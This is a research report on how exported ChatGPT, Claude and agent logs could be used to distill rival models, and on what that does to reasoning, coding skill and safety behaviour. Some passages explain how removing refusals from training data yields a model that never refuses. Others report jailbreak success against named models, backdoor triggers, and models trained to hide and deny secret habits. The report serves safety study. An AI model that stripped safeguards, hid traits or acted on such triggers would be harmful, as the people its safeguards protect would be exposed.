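What people ask for helps explain these results. Zhao and colleagues classified the opening prompts of 1,000 English conversations from WildChat and found that 61.9% were requests for help with writing. Another 13.6% were for analysis or explanation, 6.7% for code, 6.3% for facts and 6.1% for mathematics. So most of the replies show how ChatGPT writes, and only a small minority show it solving a problem with a checkable answer. The requests can also be very vague. One begins "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975", and the chatbot has to work out what the user wants to know.

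Exports may contain a different mix of conversations from WildChat. Ai2, the research institute that publishes WildChat, warns that the dataset's users were disproportionately developers and people in IT, and that anonymity may have encouraged conversations they would have avoided on a site that requires an account. Exports come from account holders, who probably ask more about their own work and studies.

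Ordinary chats are also repetitive. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) removed near-duplicates from 478,498 English conversations in WildChat, which cut the total by about a fifth, to 384,336. Ma and colleagues found only 453,889 different opening questions among 732,392 harmless conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Some of the repetition in that collection seems to come from scripts that submitted the same template repeatedly. Individual users' exports are unlikely to contain scripted prompts, but they will still overlap because thousands of students bring the same homework.

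What a recipient gains from filtering depends on the goal. A small set of conversations can greatly improve chat quality. Zheng and colleagues chose their 3,000 conversations by taking long ones with GPT-4, grouping them by similarity and keeping the most typical member of each group. The student model's conversation improved almost as much as with the full dataset, but its knowledge barely improved.

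A recipient who wants to copy a particular skill could instead keep only the conversations that involve it. If 6.3% of WildChat's English conversations open with a factual question, that is about 30,000 conversations, five times as many examples as Gudibande and colleagues needed to improve their student model on Natural Questions. At WildChat's rates, the 5 to 50 million conversations of 10,000 heavy users would include roughly 300,000 to 3 million about mathematics. A large enough collection of exports therefore begins to resemble the data from a query campaign, although many of the maths questions will be easy ones that any current model can already solve, and filtering can't supply hard problems that nobody asked.

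Recent projects tend to keep the users' words and replace the model's. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes turning 657,000 queries from WildChat and 559,000 from LMSYS's collection, along with millions from other sites, into templates for synthetic training data. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes deleting every GPT reply from WildChat to avoid training a Llama model on GPT's output. Llama wrote new replies and learned from what users said next, for example by rewriting a reply in response to a complaint. A company that treated exported conversations this way would copy little of the rival's model.

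The replies themselves matter most when the recipient's model is clearly weaker than the one that wrote them. None of these experiments tests that case with current models. The closest is the 2023 comparison on LMSYS's data, where replies from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models added at most 2.7 points on MMLU.

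## What reasoning traces and coding-agent logs add

The conversations in those experiments mostly contained finished replies. A reasoning trace or an agent log also contains the work that led to the reply, and a student model can learn more from that work than from the reply alone. In one problem from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems, a plane has 12 rows of eight seats, and passengers may use only three-quarters of the seats in each row. The question is how many seats stay empty, and the answer is 24.

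One training question asks how many seats are empty on a plane with 12 rows of 8 seats if a quarter of the seats are empty. A student model trained only on the question and the answer "24" must do the whole calculation before it writes anything, and memorizing "24" won't help it with a plane of 15 rows. A reasoning trace adds that 12 × 8 = 96, that a quarter of the seats are empty, and that 96 ÷ 4 = 24. The training loss then covers every step, and each step is fairly easy to predict from the ones before it. The student also learns to write out steps on new problems, so it can read earlier results while it works on the next one.

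### Answers, summaries and full traces

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, measured how much this helps. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on the outputs of three commercial models and tested it on GSM8K and on MATH, the benchmark of competition problems. For comparison, they also trained it on questions and answers alone. The last row of the table comes from their main experiments, in which they trained the same student on the complete reasoning of a much smaller open model.

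| Training data for Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43 | 11.25 |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75 | 12.09 |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57 | 16.33 |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78 | 14.83 |
| Full traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | about 57 | 15.17 |

The untrained score of 0.76% probably understates Llama's ability to do arithmetic, since a base model often fails to give an answer in the expected form. But training on questions and answers should have taught it the form, and it still scored only 3.43%. Nearly all the improvement on GSM8K therefore came from the written-out reasoning. Much of that improvement may have come from the student learning to apply maths it already knew, one step at a time. The MATH results fit this explanation. The commercial traces added only 0.8 to 5.1 points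 over training on questions and answers, presumably because a small model that can't carry out the steps of a competition problem gains little from learning to write them down.

The commercial traces in this experiment were summaries, because the three providers don't release the full reasoning. The students trained on summaries scored within about five points of the one trained on full traces, and two of them came close to it or beat it on MATH. The comparison is rough because the teachers differed, and the results don't show exactly how much the summarising removed. Allouah and colleagues conclude that summaries carry less information than full traces, but that providers shouldn't assume summaries eliminate the risk of distillation.

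Exports rarely contain full traces from commercial models. A recipient would find full traces mostly in the logs of agents that run open models, whose reasoning is visible to anyone. The summaries in the experiment correspond to the "thoughts" in a ChatGPT export and to the thinking blocks in a Claude export, where those contain any text. The bare headings in recent Codex logs contain much less detail than those summaries and may be little more useful than no reasoning at all. An answer alone corresponds to a reply such as "24 seats". Such replies are fairly unusual, since chatbots normally explain their solutions to maths problems, and the explanation stays in the export even if the provider removes all the reasoning. The experiment didn't test explained answers separately, but they contain the same kind of steps and should help a student in the same way.

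The main experiments used about 5,000 training problems from each benchmark. If about 6% of exported conversations are about maths, as in WildChat, a recipient would need about 80,000 conversations to find 5,000 maths problems. That is roughly the exports of 16 to 160 heavy users, and the recipient would need more to make up for discarded repeats and easy questions.

How well a student model learns from a trace also depends on how detailed the trace is. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for coding and computer security, found that even its smaller student models learned reliably from the detailed traces of models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7. Students below roughly 300 billion parameters did not learn reliably from the concise traces typical of stronger models, at the level of Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, because they copied the short form without the computation behind it.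 If the same applies to summaries, reasoning from today's best models would be more useful to a large competitor than to a hobbyist with a small model.

### Distillation followed by reinforcement learning

Most tests of distillation, including this one, stop when fine-tuning ends, but a company that wanted the best possible model would go on to RL. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on the same set of maths questions by distillation, RL, or distillation followed by RL. The teacher was usually a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained with RL. Averaged over three maths benchmarks, RL alone beat distillation alone for every student but one, and distillation followed by RL beat both. The researchers tested the combination only on students with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters because they lacked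 the computing power to run RL on larger distilled models.

The combination of training on traces and RL works because RL can only reward what a model already manages to do occasionally. In GRPO, a common form of RL, the model attempts the same task several times, and training favours the attempts that scored better than the others. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model learns nothing from a task when all its attempts get the same reward. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 tries. If RL gives it eight tries, all eight will fail more than 99% of the time. If training on traces then raises its success rate to one in 20, a test straight after distillation would show a gain of only about five percentage points on these problems. But eight tries would now include at least one success about a third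 of the time, more than 40 times as often as before, and RL can build on those successes.

Javaheri and colleagues found this pattern in their own models. They measured pass@k, the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. RL raised single-attempt accuracy more than distillation did, but distillation raised pass@k more when k was large. They attribute the difference to the loss formula, which heavily penalises the student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher wrote. The student therefore spreads its probability over more approaches, including some that lead to mistakes. RL then concentrates it on the approaches that work.

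A test straight after distillation may thus understate the value of a modest set of traces. The recipient needs only enough examples for its model to sometimes succeed, and can then use its own computing power to improve the model further. Some evidence suggests this holds for bigger models too. Javaheri and colleagues note that DeepSeek built R1 through three rounds of distillation and RL, using its own models' outputs. The paper's experiments cover only maths, though, and a large model that already solves most of a user's problems has less need of initial examples. Open models that show their full reasoning can also provide those examples, so exported traces help here only where the commercial model solves problems that the open ones can't.

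### What a coding session teaches

In a typical coding session, a user reports a bug, and the agent searches the project for the relevant function, opens the file, edits it and runs the tests. A test fails, so the agent reads the error message and edits the file again. Researchers call this sequence of actions, results and reasoning a trajectory. *SERA* (2026), which describes a method for training coding agents, notes that trajectories can be 32,000 or more tokens long, and that a model that can't reliably produce valid tool calls cannot work as a coding agent. A student that trains on trajectories learns the format of the calls, when to search, what to read first and how to react to an error.

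These decisions remain readable in the log even when the thinking blocks are empty, because a coding agent such as Claude Code has to run its commands on the user's computer. Developers do train on coding sessions without reasoning. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two coding models, such sessions made up about 30% of the fine-tuning data by tokens, and an equal number of sessions with reasoning made up another 45%. An open model generated the sessions without reasoning, so the developers didn't need a competitor's logs.

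A few hundred sessions can be enough to improve a model. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an earlier project, SWE-Gym, in which fewer than 500 successful trajectories raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score by 14 points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. One programmer can easily accumulate 500 sessions. However, SWE-Gym used tasks with automatic tests and kept only the trajectories whose final code passed them. Users' sessions rarely include such tests.

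Raw coding-agent logs appear to contain many mistakes. In the SWE-chat collection by Baumann and colleagues, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 46% of turns, and only 59% of the code the agents wrote survived into the users' saved versions. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, it introduced 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as people writing their own code. Training a student model on unfiltered sessions would teach it bad habits along with good ones. A recipient could filter sessions by whether the user kept the code. SWE-chat's logging tool records this, but an ordinary Claude Code log does not.

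No published experiment seems to have fine-tuned a model directly on donated Claude Code or Codex sessions and measured the improvement. The nearest results come from other kinds of recording. For *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) paid 1,246 developers to let an extension record everything they did in their code editor for three days, then trained models to predict what a developer was trying to do. Models trained only on recordings simulated by a language model did not transfer well to real work, but training on simulated recordings before real ones helped. Most of what the extension captured, such as scrolling and copying, never appears in an agent log.

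*Trace2World* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used recordings differently. It inferred how apps respond to each action from 1,570 traces of interactions with them, and used this to build 50 simulated apps. A model trained with RL in these simulations gained 16.3 points on 100 tasks on real devices. The useful part of the traces was the apps' behaviour, and the model learned from its own attempts. In a coding log, the corresponding part is the tool results, which no AI model wrote.

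### Users' tasks and corrections without the replies

A recipient could delete every reply in an export, keep the users' tasks and complaints, and have its own model attempt the tasks. Feuer and Hegde tested a simple version of this by replacing the replies in about 247,000 WildChat conversations with new ones from an open Qwen model, then adding two smaller sets of exam questions and algebra. Llama-3.1-8B did better on average across nine benchmarks after training on this mix than after training on Tulu 3, a respected public dataset two and a half times the size. Some publishers already set different terms for prompts and replies. The French government's chatbot comparison site releases its conversations openly, but *compar:IA* (2026) explains that proprietary models' replies are for analysis and evaluation only, which leaves the users' prompts as the part that any developer may train on.

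Developers can also learn from prompts what people want. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes training three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with different shares of data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on competing replies. The version trained with none of this data beat a Llama model in 23.5% of comparisons on hard prompts from the same site, and the version trained with 70% won 49.9%. The score on the knowledge test MMLU was slightly lower with 70% Arena data, at 65.9% compared with 66.5%, so the model got better at what Arena users ask without learning more facts. The Arena data included replies, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts. But the paper points out that a developer can benefit without training on such data, for example by using its mix of topics to decide how much of each other dataset to include.

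The users' follow-up messages may be more valuable still. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on 14,000 WildChat conversations in which users reacted to a reply. In one of their examples, a user asks for YES or NO to the question of whether water is wet, the assistant answers with a full sentence, and the user complains. The method has the student read the conversation with and without the complaint and compares the probability it gives to each token of the old reply:

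`A_i = log [ p_student(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / p_student(y_i | x, y_<i) ]`

Here o is the user's follow-up and y_i is a token of the old reply. If the complaint lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from 0.6 to 0.1, A is −1.79, and training makes that comma less likely. Tokens that the complaint makes more likely get a positive value. When the user changes the subject, the values stay close to zero and training barely changes the model.

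Learning from users' reactions raised Qwen3-4B's win rate on AlpacaEval, in which another model compares two answers, from 37.9% to 46.1%. Fine-tuning it to imitate the logged replies instead lowered the rate to 18.9%. Imitation also lowered its score on a knowledge test by seven points, while learning from reactions left that score unchanged. The logged replies came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so imitating a 2026 model would probably do less damage. Three other student models gained at most 2.6 points from users' reactions. The method still needs the logged reply, but only as the text the user reacted to. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* goes further by scoring new replies against preferences inferred from a user's long-term history. An export is well suited to this because it contains one person's conversations over months or years.

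Coding tasks are harder to reuse. For RL, the recipient's model needs the project as it was when the user asked for help and an automatic way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. *RealClawBench* (2026), which turns a coding agent's logs into test tasks, notes that raw sessions may depend on files that exist only on the user's computer, leave the user's intention unstated, or have no clear standard of success. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) explain in *SWE-WhatIf* that a user's recorded replies may make no sense once a new agent takes a different path, so they built a simulated user that adapts its replies to what the new agent does.

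In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Meta tried to turn 11,260 sessions from DataClaw, SWE-chat and two other sources into tasks that any agent could attempt, and ended up with only 109, or 0.97%. They filtered strictly because they wanted a benchmark, requiring several user messages and a public, mature project. A company looking for training tasks could keep more. Even at their rate, a collection the size of AgentLogs would yield about 3,500 tasks, and Zhang and colleagues used only 512 in each of their training sets.

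The quality of the automatic tests then becomes the main problem. Zhang and colleagues checked the tasks in SWE-Gym, whose tests were written by the projects' own developers. Of the tasks their base model never solved, 74% had a test that rejected correct solutions. Models trained on a checked set of tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on the original set. A recipient of exports would usually have to write the tests itself, with only the conversation to show what the user wanted.

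A company could also use the logs to learn how users behave and take the tasks from elsewhere. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes building user profiles from SWE-chat and having a model play those users in new training sessions, with coding tasks from existing RL datasets. Companies with a popular coding product have less need for other people's logs. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, trained its Composer 2 model by RL in settings that imitate real Cursor sessions as closely as possible, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a system that learns from users' replies and tool results while the agent is in use. Exported logs would help most for a company with a capable model but few users.

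## What happens to refusals and other safety behaviour

When ChatGPT declines a request, the user's export includes the refusal, and a student model trained on the file learns from it as it does from any other reply. The student may pick up some of the teacher's caution along with its style. Commercial assistants also use filters outside the model to block some requests and replies, but exports don't include those filters. The student's caution depends mostly on what the recipient does with the refusals in the file and what safeguards its own model already had.

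### Copying refusals

Gudibande and colleagues tested whether the student models they had trained on ShareGPT conversations had also picked up ChatGPT's caution. They gave each model sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, which often lead language models to write something offensive, and had an automatic rater score the continuations. The students were significantly less toxic than the untuned models, and the more ChatGPT data they had trained on, the less toxic they were. They had learned to abstain much as ChatGPT does, which the researchers saw as one of the real benefits of imitation.

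But the test covers only a mild kind of safety. Avoiding offensive language is close to a matter of tone, which these students copied best. The result doesn't show whether they would have refused to help somebody build a weapon. Few ShareGPT users are likely to have asked for that, so the data probably contained few examples of ChatGPT refusing such requests.

Some people wanted the abilities without the refusals. In the Hugging Face discussion *sharegpt dataset*, winglian asked a chatbot's developers to consider releasing a version based on a ShareGPT dataset with fewer "as an AI model" replies. Somebody replied with a link to a variant of Vicuna that used this dataset. The dataset's name includes "unfiltered", although its makers had filtered it an extra time to remove refusals.

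A small example shows how much such filtering can change. Suppose an export contains 1,000 exchanges, and in 20 of them the user asks for help getting into somebody else's email account. The assistant refuses 15 times and answers five times. If r is the student's probability of refusing this kind of request, and we ignore the exact wording of the replies, the imitation loss on these exchanges is

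`L = −15 log r − 5 log(1 − r)`

which is smallest when r is 0.75. The student learns to refuse as often as the teacher did. A recipient who deletes every refusal removes only 1.5% of the file, but the first term disappears and the loss is now smallest when r is zero.

| What the recipient keeps | Refusals | Answers | Refusal rate the student learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 15 | 5 | 75% |
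| Everything except the refusals | 0 | 5 | 0% |
| Everything except the five answers | 15 | 0 | 100% |
| No requests of this kind | 0 | 0 | Depends on the starting model |

Real students would fall between these figures, because they also generalise from other topics and from their earlier training. But the recipient can choose any row of the table with a simple search, and the teacher's developer cannot control that choice.

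*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use models without safeguards, searched 500 replies from each of ten datasets for 227 typical refusal phrases. Seven ordinary datasets averaged 58 matches, or nearly 12% of replies, though some of these were probably apologies. A dataset labelled as having its refusals removed had none. It also contained only two toxic replies, while the ordinary datasets averaged 15. Its makers had removed the refusals without adding harmful material, so a developer who checked it for dangerous content would have found almost nothing wrong.

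Models without refusals are now easy to find. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) cites a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj of 8,608 such models on Hugging Face, which complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. The most active 5% of producers had made 60% of them. Many developers remove refusals by editing a finished model's weights directly, which requires no conversations. Someone who only wants a model that never refuses therefore has little reason to collect exported conversations.

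Publishers of conversations tend to leave filtering and safety measures to whoever trains on them. *sharetrawl* is a collection of conversations that people published from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants. It contains some harmful material, and applicants for access must agree to apply their own filtering and safety measures before training.

### Whether distilled models lose their safeguards

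Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese companies of running query campaigns against Claude, argues that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards" that keep people from using AI to develop bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House warned in April that distillation can strip away guardrails meant to keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", which are a different kind of safeguard from refusals to discuss bioweapons.

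The word "retain" is slightly misleading, because a student never had Claude's safeguards. It starts with its own weights and learns whatever the collected replies contain. Anthropic says the three campaigns targeted coding, reasoning and tool use. Claude rarely refuses requests for help with ordinary programming, so a student trained on such data would learn Claude's way of working but very little about what Claude declines to do. Exports of ordinary chats cover whatever people ask, so they should contain more refusals than data from a campaign aimed at coding, which makes exports look somewhat safer in this respect.

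A student can also lose its own safeguards. Most recipients would probably start from a model that already refuses dangerous requests, and researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning a chatbot on ordinary, harmless instructions can weaken its refusals. This is unsurprising given the loss formula. If every reply in the data is helpful, each training step makes compliance a little more likely, and the data contains no refusals to counteract this.

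Fine-tuning on harmless data can greatly weaken a model's safety behaviour. In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) substantially lowered the safety scores of 16 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Gemini and GPT, by fine-tuning them on 1,000 harmless examples. They designed the examples to disrupt refusals, so the same number of ordinary chats would presumably do less harm, but one heavy user's export can contain that many conversations. A careful recipient would mix refusals into the data or repeat its own safety training afterwards. A hobbyist might do neither, and might not notice the weakened safety behaviour because the model would still seem polite.

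Several models from companies accused of distillation have undergone safety tests. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists the six companies that US security agencies named in September: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The accusations concern query campaigns, so the tests give only indirect evidence about distillation from exported conversation histories.

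The most detailed test is in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI sent the model 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added a public jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals. But it never refused when it worked as an agent on ten tasks that involved developing software exploits. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models tested but much more often than the American ones.

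The biology comparison is uneven because CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with the companies' external filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own servers. Some of the gap may therefore come from filters, which no form of distillation could have copied. GLM-5.2's weights are also public, so anyone who runs the model themselves can remove the refusals it does have.

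Results for the other companies are mixed too. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. In an earlier evaluation, NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, found that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* notes that the testers ran the DeepSeek models locally, so the results don't reflect any filters on DeepSeek's own service. In *Security Stress Test*, by the research group FAR.AI, the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every direct harmful request, but attackers with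 little skill got past its safeguards at least 98% of the time.

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro refuse most plain requests for help with something harmful, so the claim that distilled models have their protections "stripped out entirely" is too strong for trained refusals. Both models do worse when someone disguises the request or gives them a harmful task to carry out as agents. One would expect roughly this pattern from a student model that had copied how refusals sound and had seen few in agent sessions, but also from a model whose developer had spent less on safety training, whether or not it used distillation. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare versions of the same model trained with and without distillation, and nobody outside the companies seems to have done so.

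The companies' own decisions affect which restrictions their models have. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude to write harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from censored topics. If so, DeepSeek used distillation to add a restriction that Claude doesn't have. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot added a restriction by removing hacking material from training before it released the model's weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, though its predecessor had scored only 33%.

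### What outside filters keep out of an export

A filter that stays on the provider's servers can still affect what a recipient gets, because the answers it blocks never reach the user and so can't be in the file. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* uses this to explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but badly at hacking. In 41 attempts in the British and American test, the model never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. The most capable models succeeded in 20 of 41 attempts on average.

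The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about offensive hacking, so a dataset built from Claude's replies would contain few answers to such requests. The testers had switched off the American models' external filters, which exposed abilities that ordinary customers can hardly use.

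This is plausible, and it would apply even more strongly to exports than to query campaigns, since ordinary users try less hard to get past the filters. But Kimi K3 may have been weaker at hacking for other reasons. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out three months later and scored far higher even with the hacking material removed, so if missing answers did hold Moonshot back, the effect didn't last long.

### Traits that nobody can see in the text

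A recipient can search an export for refusals or offensive language and decide what to keep, but a trait that leaves no visible sign is harder to filter. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, found that a student model can acquire such a trait from text that appears unrelated to it, which they call subliminal learning.

In their best-known experiment, they instructed one copy of a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls. They then had this copy, the teacher, continue lists of numbers, producing sequences such as "285, 574, 384". They discarded any reply that contained something other than numbers and punctuation, and fine-tuned a second copy, which had no instruction about owls, on the rest. After the training, the second copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from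 a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

Worse traits could pass the same way. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which is known to make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, and had it generate numbers. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful or hostile answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times as often as the control models.

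The more relevant test for exports used reasoning traces. The misaligned teacher model solved school maths problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment. The student trained on these solutions still gave misaligned answers, including some that recommended murder, about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

Cloud and colleagues also proved that part of this follows from how neural networks learn. The simplest case is easy to derive. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and some training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the table of numbers that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student trains to reduce the square of this difference, its first small step moves its weights in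 the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that direction and the teacher's own change is

`Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0`

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, and except in rare cases it moves towards it. The argument relies on the shared starting point, whatever the subject of the text. In a model with different weights, the same change Δ would have a different effect, and the overlap could be positive or negative.

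The experiments fit this explanation. Students that started from a different model generally did not pick up the teacher's favourite animal. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed preferences to each other and reportedly share starting weights. Showing a model the numbers in its prompt, without training it on them, had no effect either.

It is less clear how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the animal experiments with small open models and concluded that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest for medium-sized additions and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on context. One Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4%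 afterwards, but only 12.9% when the researchers left out the system prompt used in training. They could not examine the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

LoRA is popular with hobbyists because it needs much less computing power, so a limit of this kind would protect large companies more than small ones. The original traits were also simple, and Nature Asia notes that results for favourite animals are weak evidence of how more complex traits would spread.

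### The October 2026 experiments

Two papers from October 2026 tested more complicated traits. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) used 14 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Other researchers had given each version a secret habit, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained it to deny it. Prasanna and colleagues had these models answer everyday chat questions, then trained the original Llama on the answers.

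When asked directly, the students described the secret habit in 65% of their answers on average at the best point in training, compared with 22% for their teachers. One teacher's habit was to grow more cheerful as a conversation went on. Its student learned this from single replies, which can't show a change over several turns. These runs used the teacher's word probabilities, which an export lacks. The effect was weaker but persisted when the students trained on text alone, and deleting every reply that visibly showed the habit made no significant difference.

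The students in these tests were describing themselves, so the figures don't measure how often they acted on what they had learned. The shared base mattered again, since most of the increase disappeared when the student was a smaller Llama model with a different base.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, studied backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a certain word or phrase, the trigger, appears in the prompt, and then does what its attacker trained it to do. The teacher models here were trained to refuse, and they refused nearly every prompt that contained the trigger. The researchers then trained student models on either 3,000 of the teachers' replies to ordinary questions or 3,000 of their number sequences.

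| Model | Prompts with the trigger refused |
|---|---|
| Teachers with the backdoor | 99.6% |
| Students before distillation | 2.2% |
| Students trained on the teachers' text | 1.7% |
| Students trained on word probabilities | 20.5% |

Training on text did not pass on the backdoor at all. Training on word probabilities often did, and one student model refused 85.5% of prompts with the trigger. Mansurov and colleagues explain that a backdoor appears only when the trigger is present, so ordinary replies contain almost no evidence of it, while the probabilities contain more. They ran most experiments only once, with small Qwen and Gemma models, but the gap between the two methods is too large to be chance.

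The same reasoning applies to ordinary refusals. A refusal to help with a nerve agent also appears only under a rare condition. If none of the users who contributed exports asked about nerve agents, the files contain no example of the refusal. A student trained on replies about essays and spreadsheets can learn ChatGPT's general politeness, but it is unlikely to learn this refusal, which is among ChatGPT's most important safeguards.

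Knowledge spread more easily than the backdoor. When a teacher had trained on the questions of a science test called GPQA, students trained only on its replies to unrelated questions raised their average score on a closely related set from 26% to 31%. The researchers repeated the training for one student with a teacher that hadn't trained on the test, and the student didn't improve. Some of the students were smaller than their teachers, so they weren't exact copies. Models in one family may be similar enough for knowledge to spread this way, since developers often train the small ones on outputs from the large ones.

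These results are fairly reassuring for a company that trains on a rival's exported chats. Its model normally has a different base from the rival's, and it is trained only on text, so both conditions that helped hidden traits spread are missing. Visible problems in the replies, such as wrong answers, political slant or too few refusals, are a greater concern.

The risk is higher for somebody who fine-tunes an open model on logs from a modified version of the same model. Public collections of agent logs could include such logs, and the files may not name the base model. One precaution is to train repeatedly on fewer distinct examples, which Prasanna and colleagues found reduced the transfer of an animal preference while preserving most of the gain in maths. Their other experiments and those of Cloud and colleagues show that removing suspicious text is not enough to prevent transfer.

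### What a record of refusals gives away

A single refusal reveals very little about an assistant's safeguards, but exports from thousands of users would show which subjects it declines, how it words refusals, whether it offers an alternative and how consistent it is. ChatGPT exports contain dates and usually the model's name, so a reader could also see when a policy changed. Agent logs would show whether the same model is more permissive when it works with tools, as GLM-5.2 was. Recent Claude Code logs also include the system prompt, with any instructions about what to decline.

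The exported file does not include the provider's filters or their settings, and a reader may not be able to tell whether the model or a filter stopped a failed request. The reasoning that led to a refusal is usually missing or summarised. Most people also never come near the limits of what an assistant will do, so the records would contain few examples near those limits, where a malicious reader would want detail.

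Anyone with an account can learn the same things by asking, and CAISI needed only 30 requests to describe how GLM-5.2 responds to malicious questions about hacking. Exports let a reader learn them without sending suspicious requests and risking the loss of the account. They would also help researchers find refusals of harmless requests, which providers have little reason to publish.

Old records lose some of their value when a provider updates its model, though not always. In FAR.AI's test, a jailbreak written for DeepSeek's previous model worked unchanged on V4 Pro. Weaknesses may also spread from teacher to student. Mansurov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Angell and colleagues, which found that distillation on harmless data makes a jailbreak for one model more likely to work on the other. A model trained on a competitor's replies may therefore acquire some of the competitor's weaknesses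 even if it copies none of its refusals.

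## How exports compare with the query campaigns in public disputes

Most public disputes over distillation are about query campaigns, in which a company itself prompts a rival's model, often through accounts that hide who is asking. But the first prominent dispute was about conversations that users shared. In March 2023, The Information reported that Google had used ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT to train its chatbot Bard, and that the Google researcher Jacob Devlin had warned the company's leaders about this before leaving for OpenAI. Google told The Verge that it had not trained Bard on any data from ShareGPT or ChatGPT. Neither side published evidence, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

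In December of that year, xAI's chatbot Grok turned down a user's request by citing OpenAI's policy. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said the web was full of ChatGPT's output and xAI had accidentally picked some of it up in its training data. This is one of the few admissions by an American AI company that a competitor's replies ended up in its model. On his account, people had already posted enough of ChatGPT's replies online that xAI didn't have to query it or ask anyone for an export.

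### OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek

OpenAI's dispute with DeepSeek began in late January 2025, days after the Chinese company released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's own. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, but didn't publish that evidence. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed were linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API the previous autumn.

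DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when Nature published the R1 paper together with the reviewers' questions. The company denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that some web pages in its training data contained many answers written by those models, so its base model might have learned from them indirectly. xAI gave much the same explanation, and the two are equally hard to check from outside.

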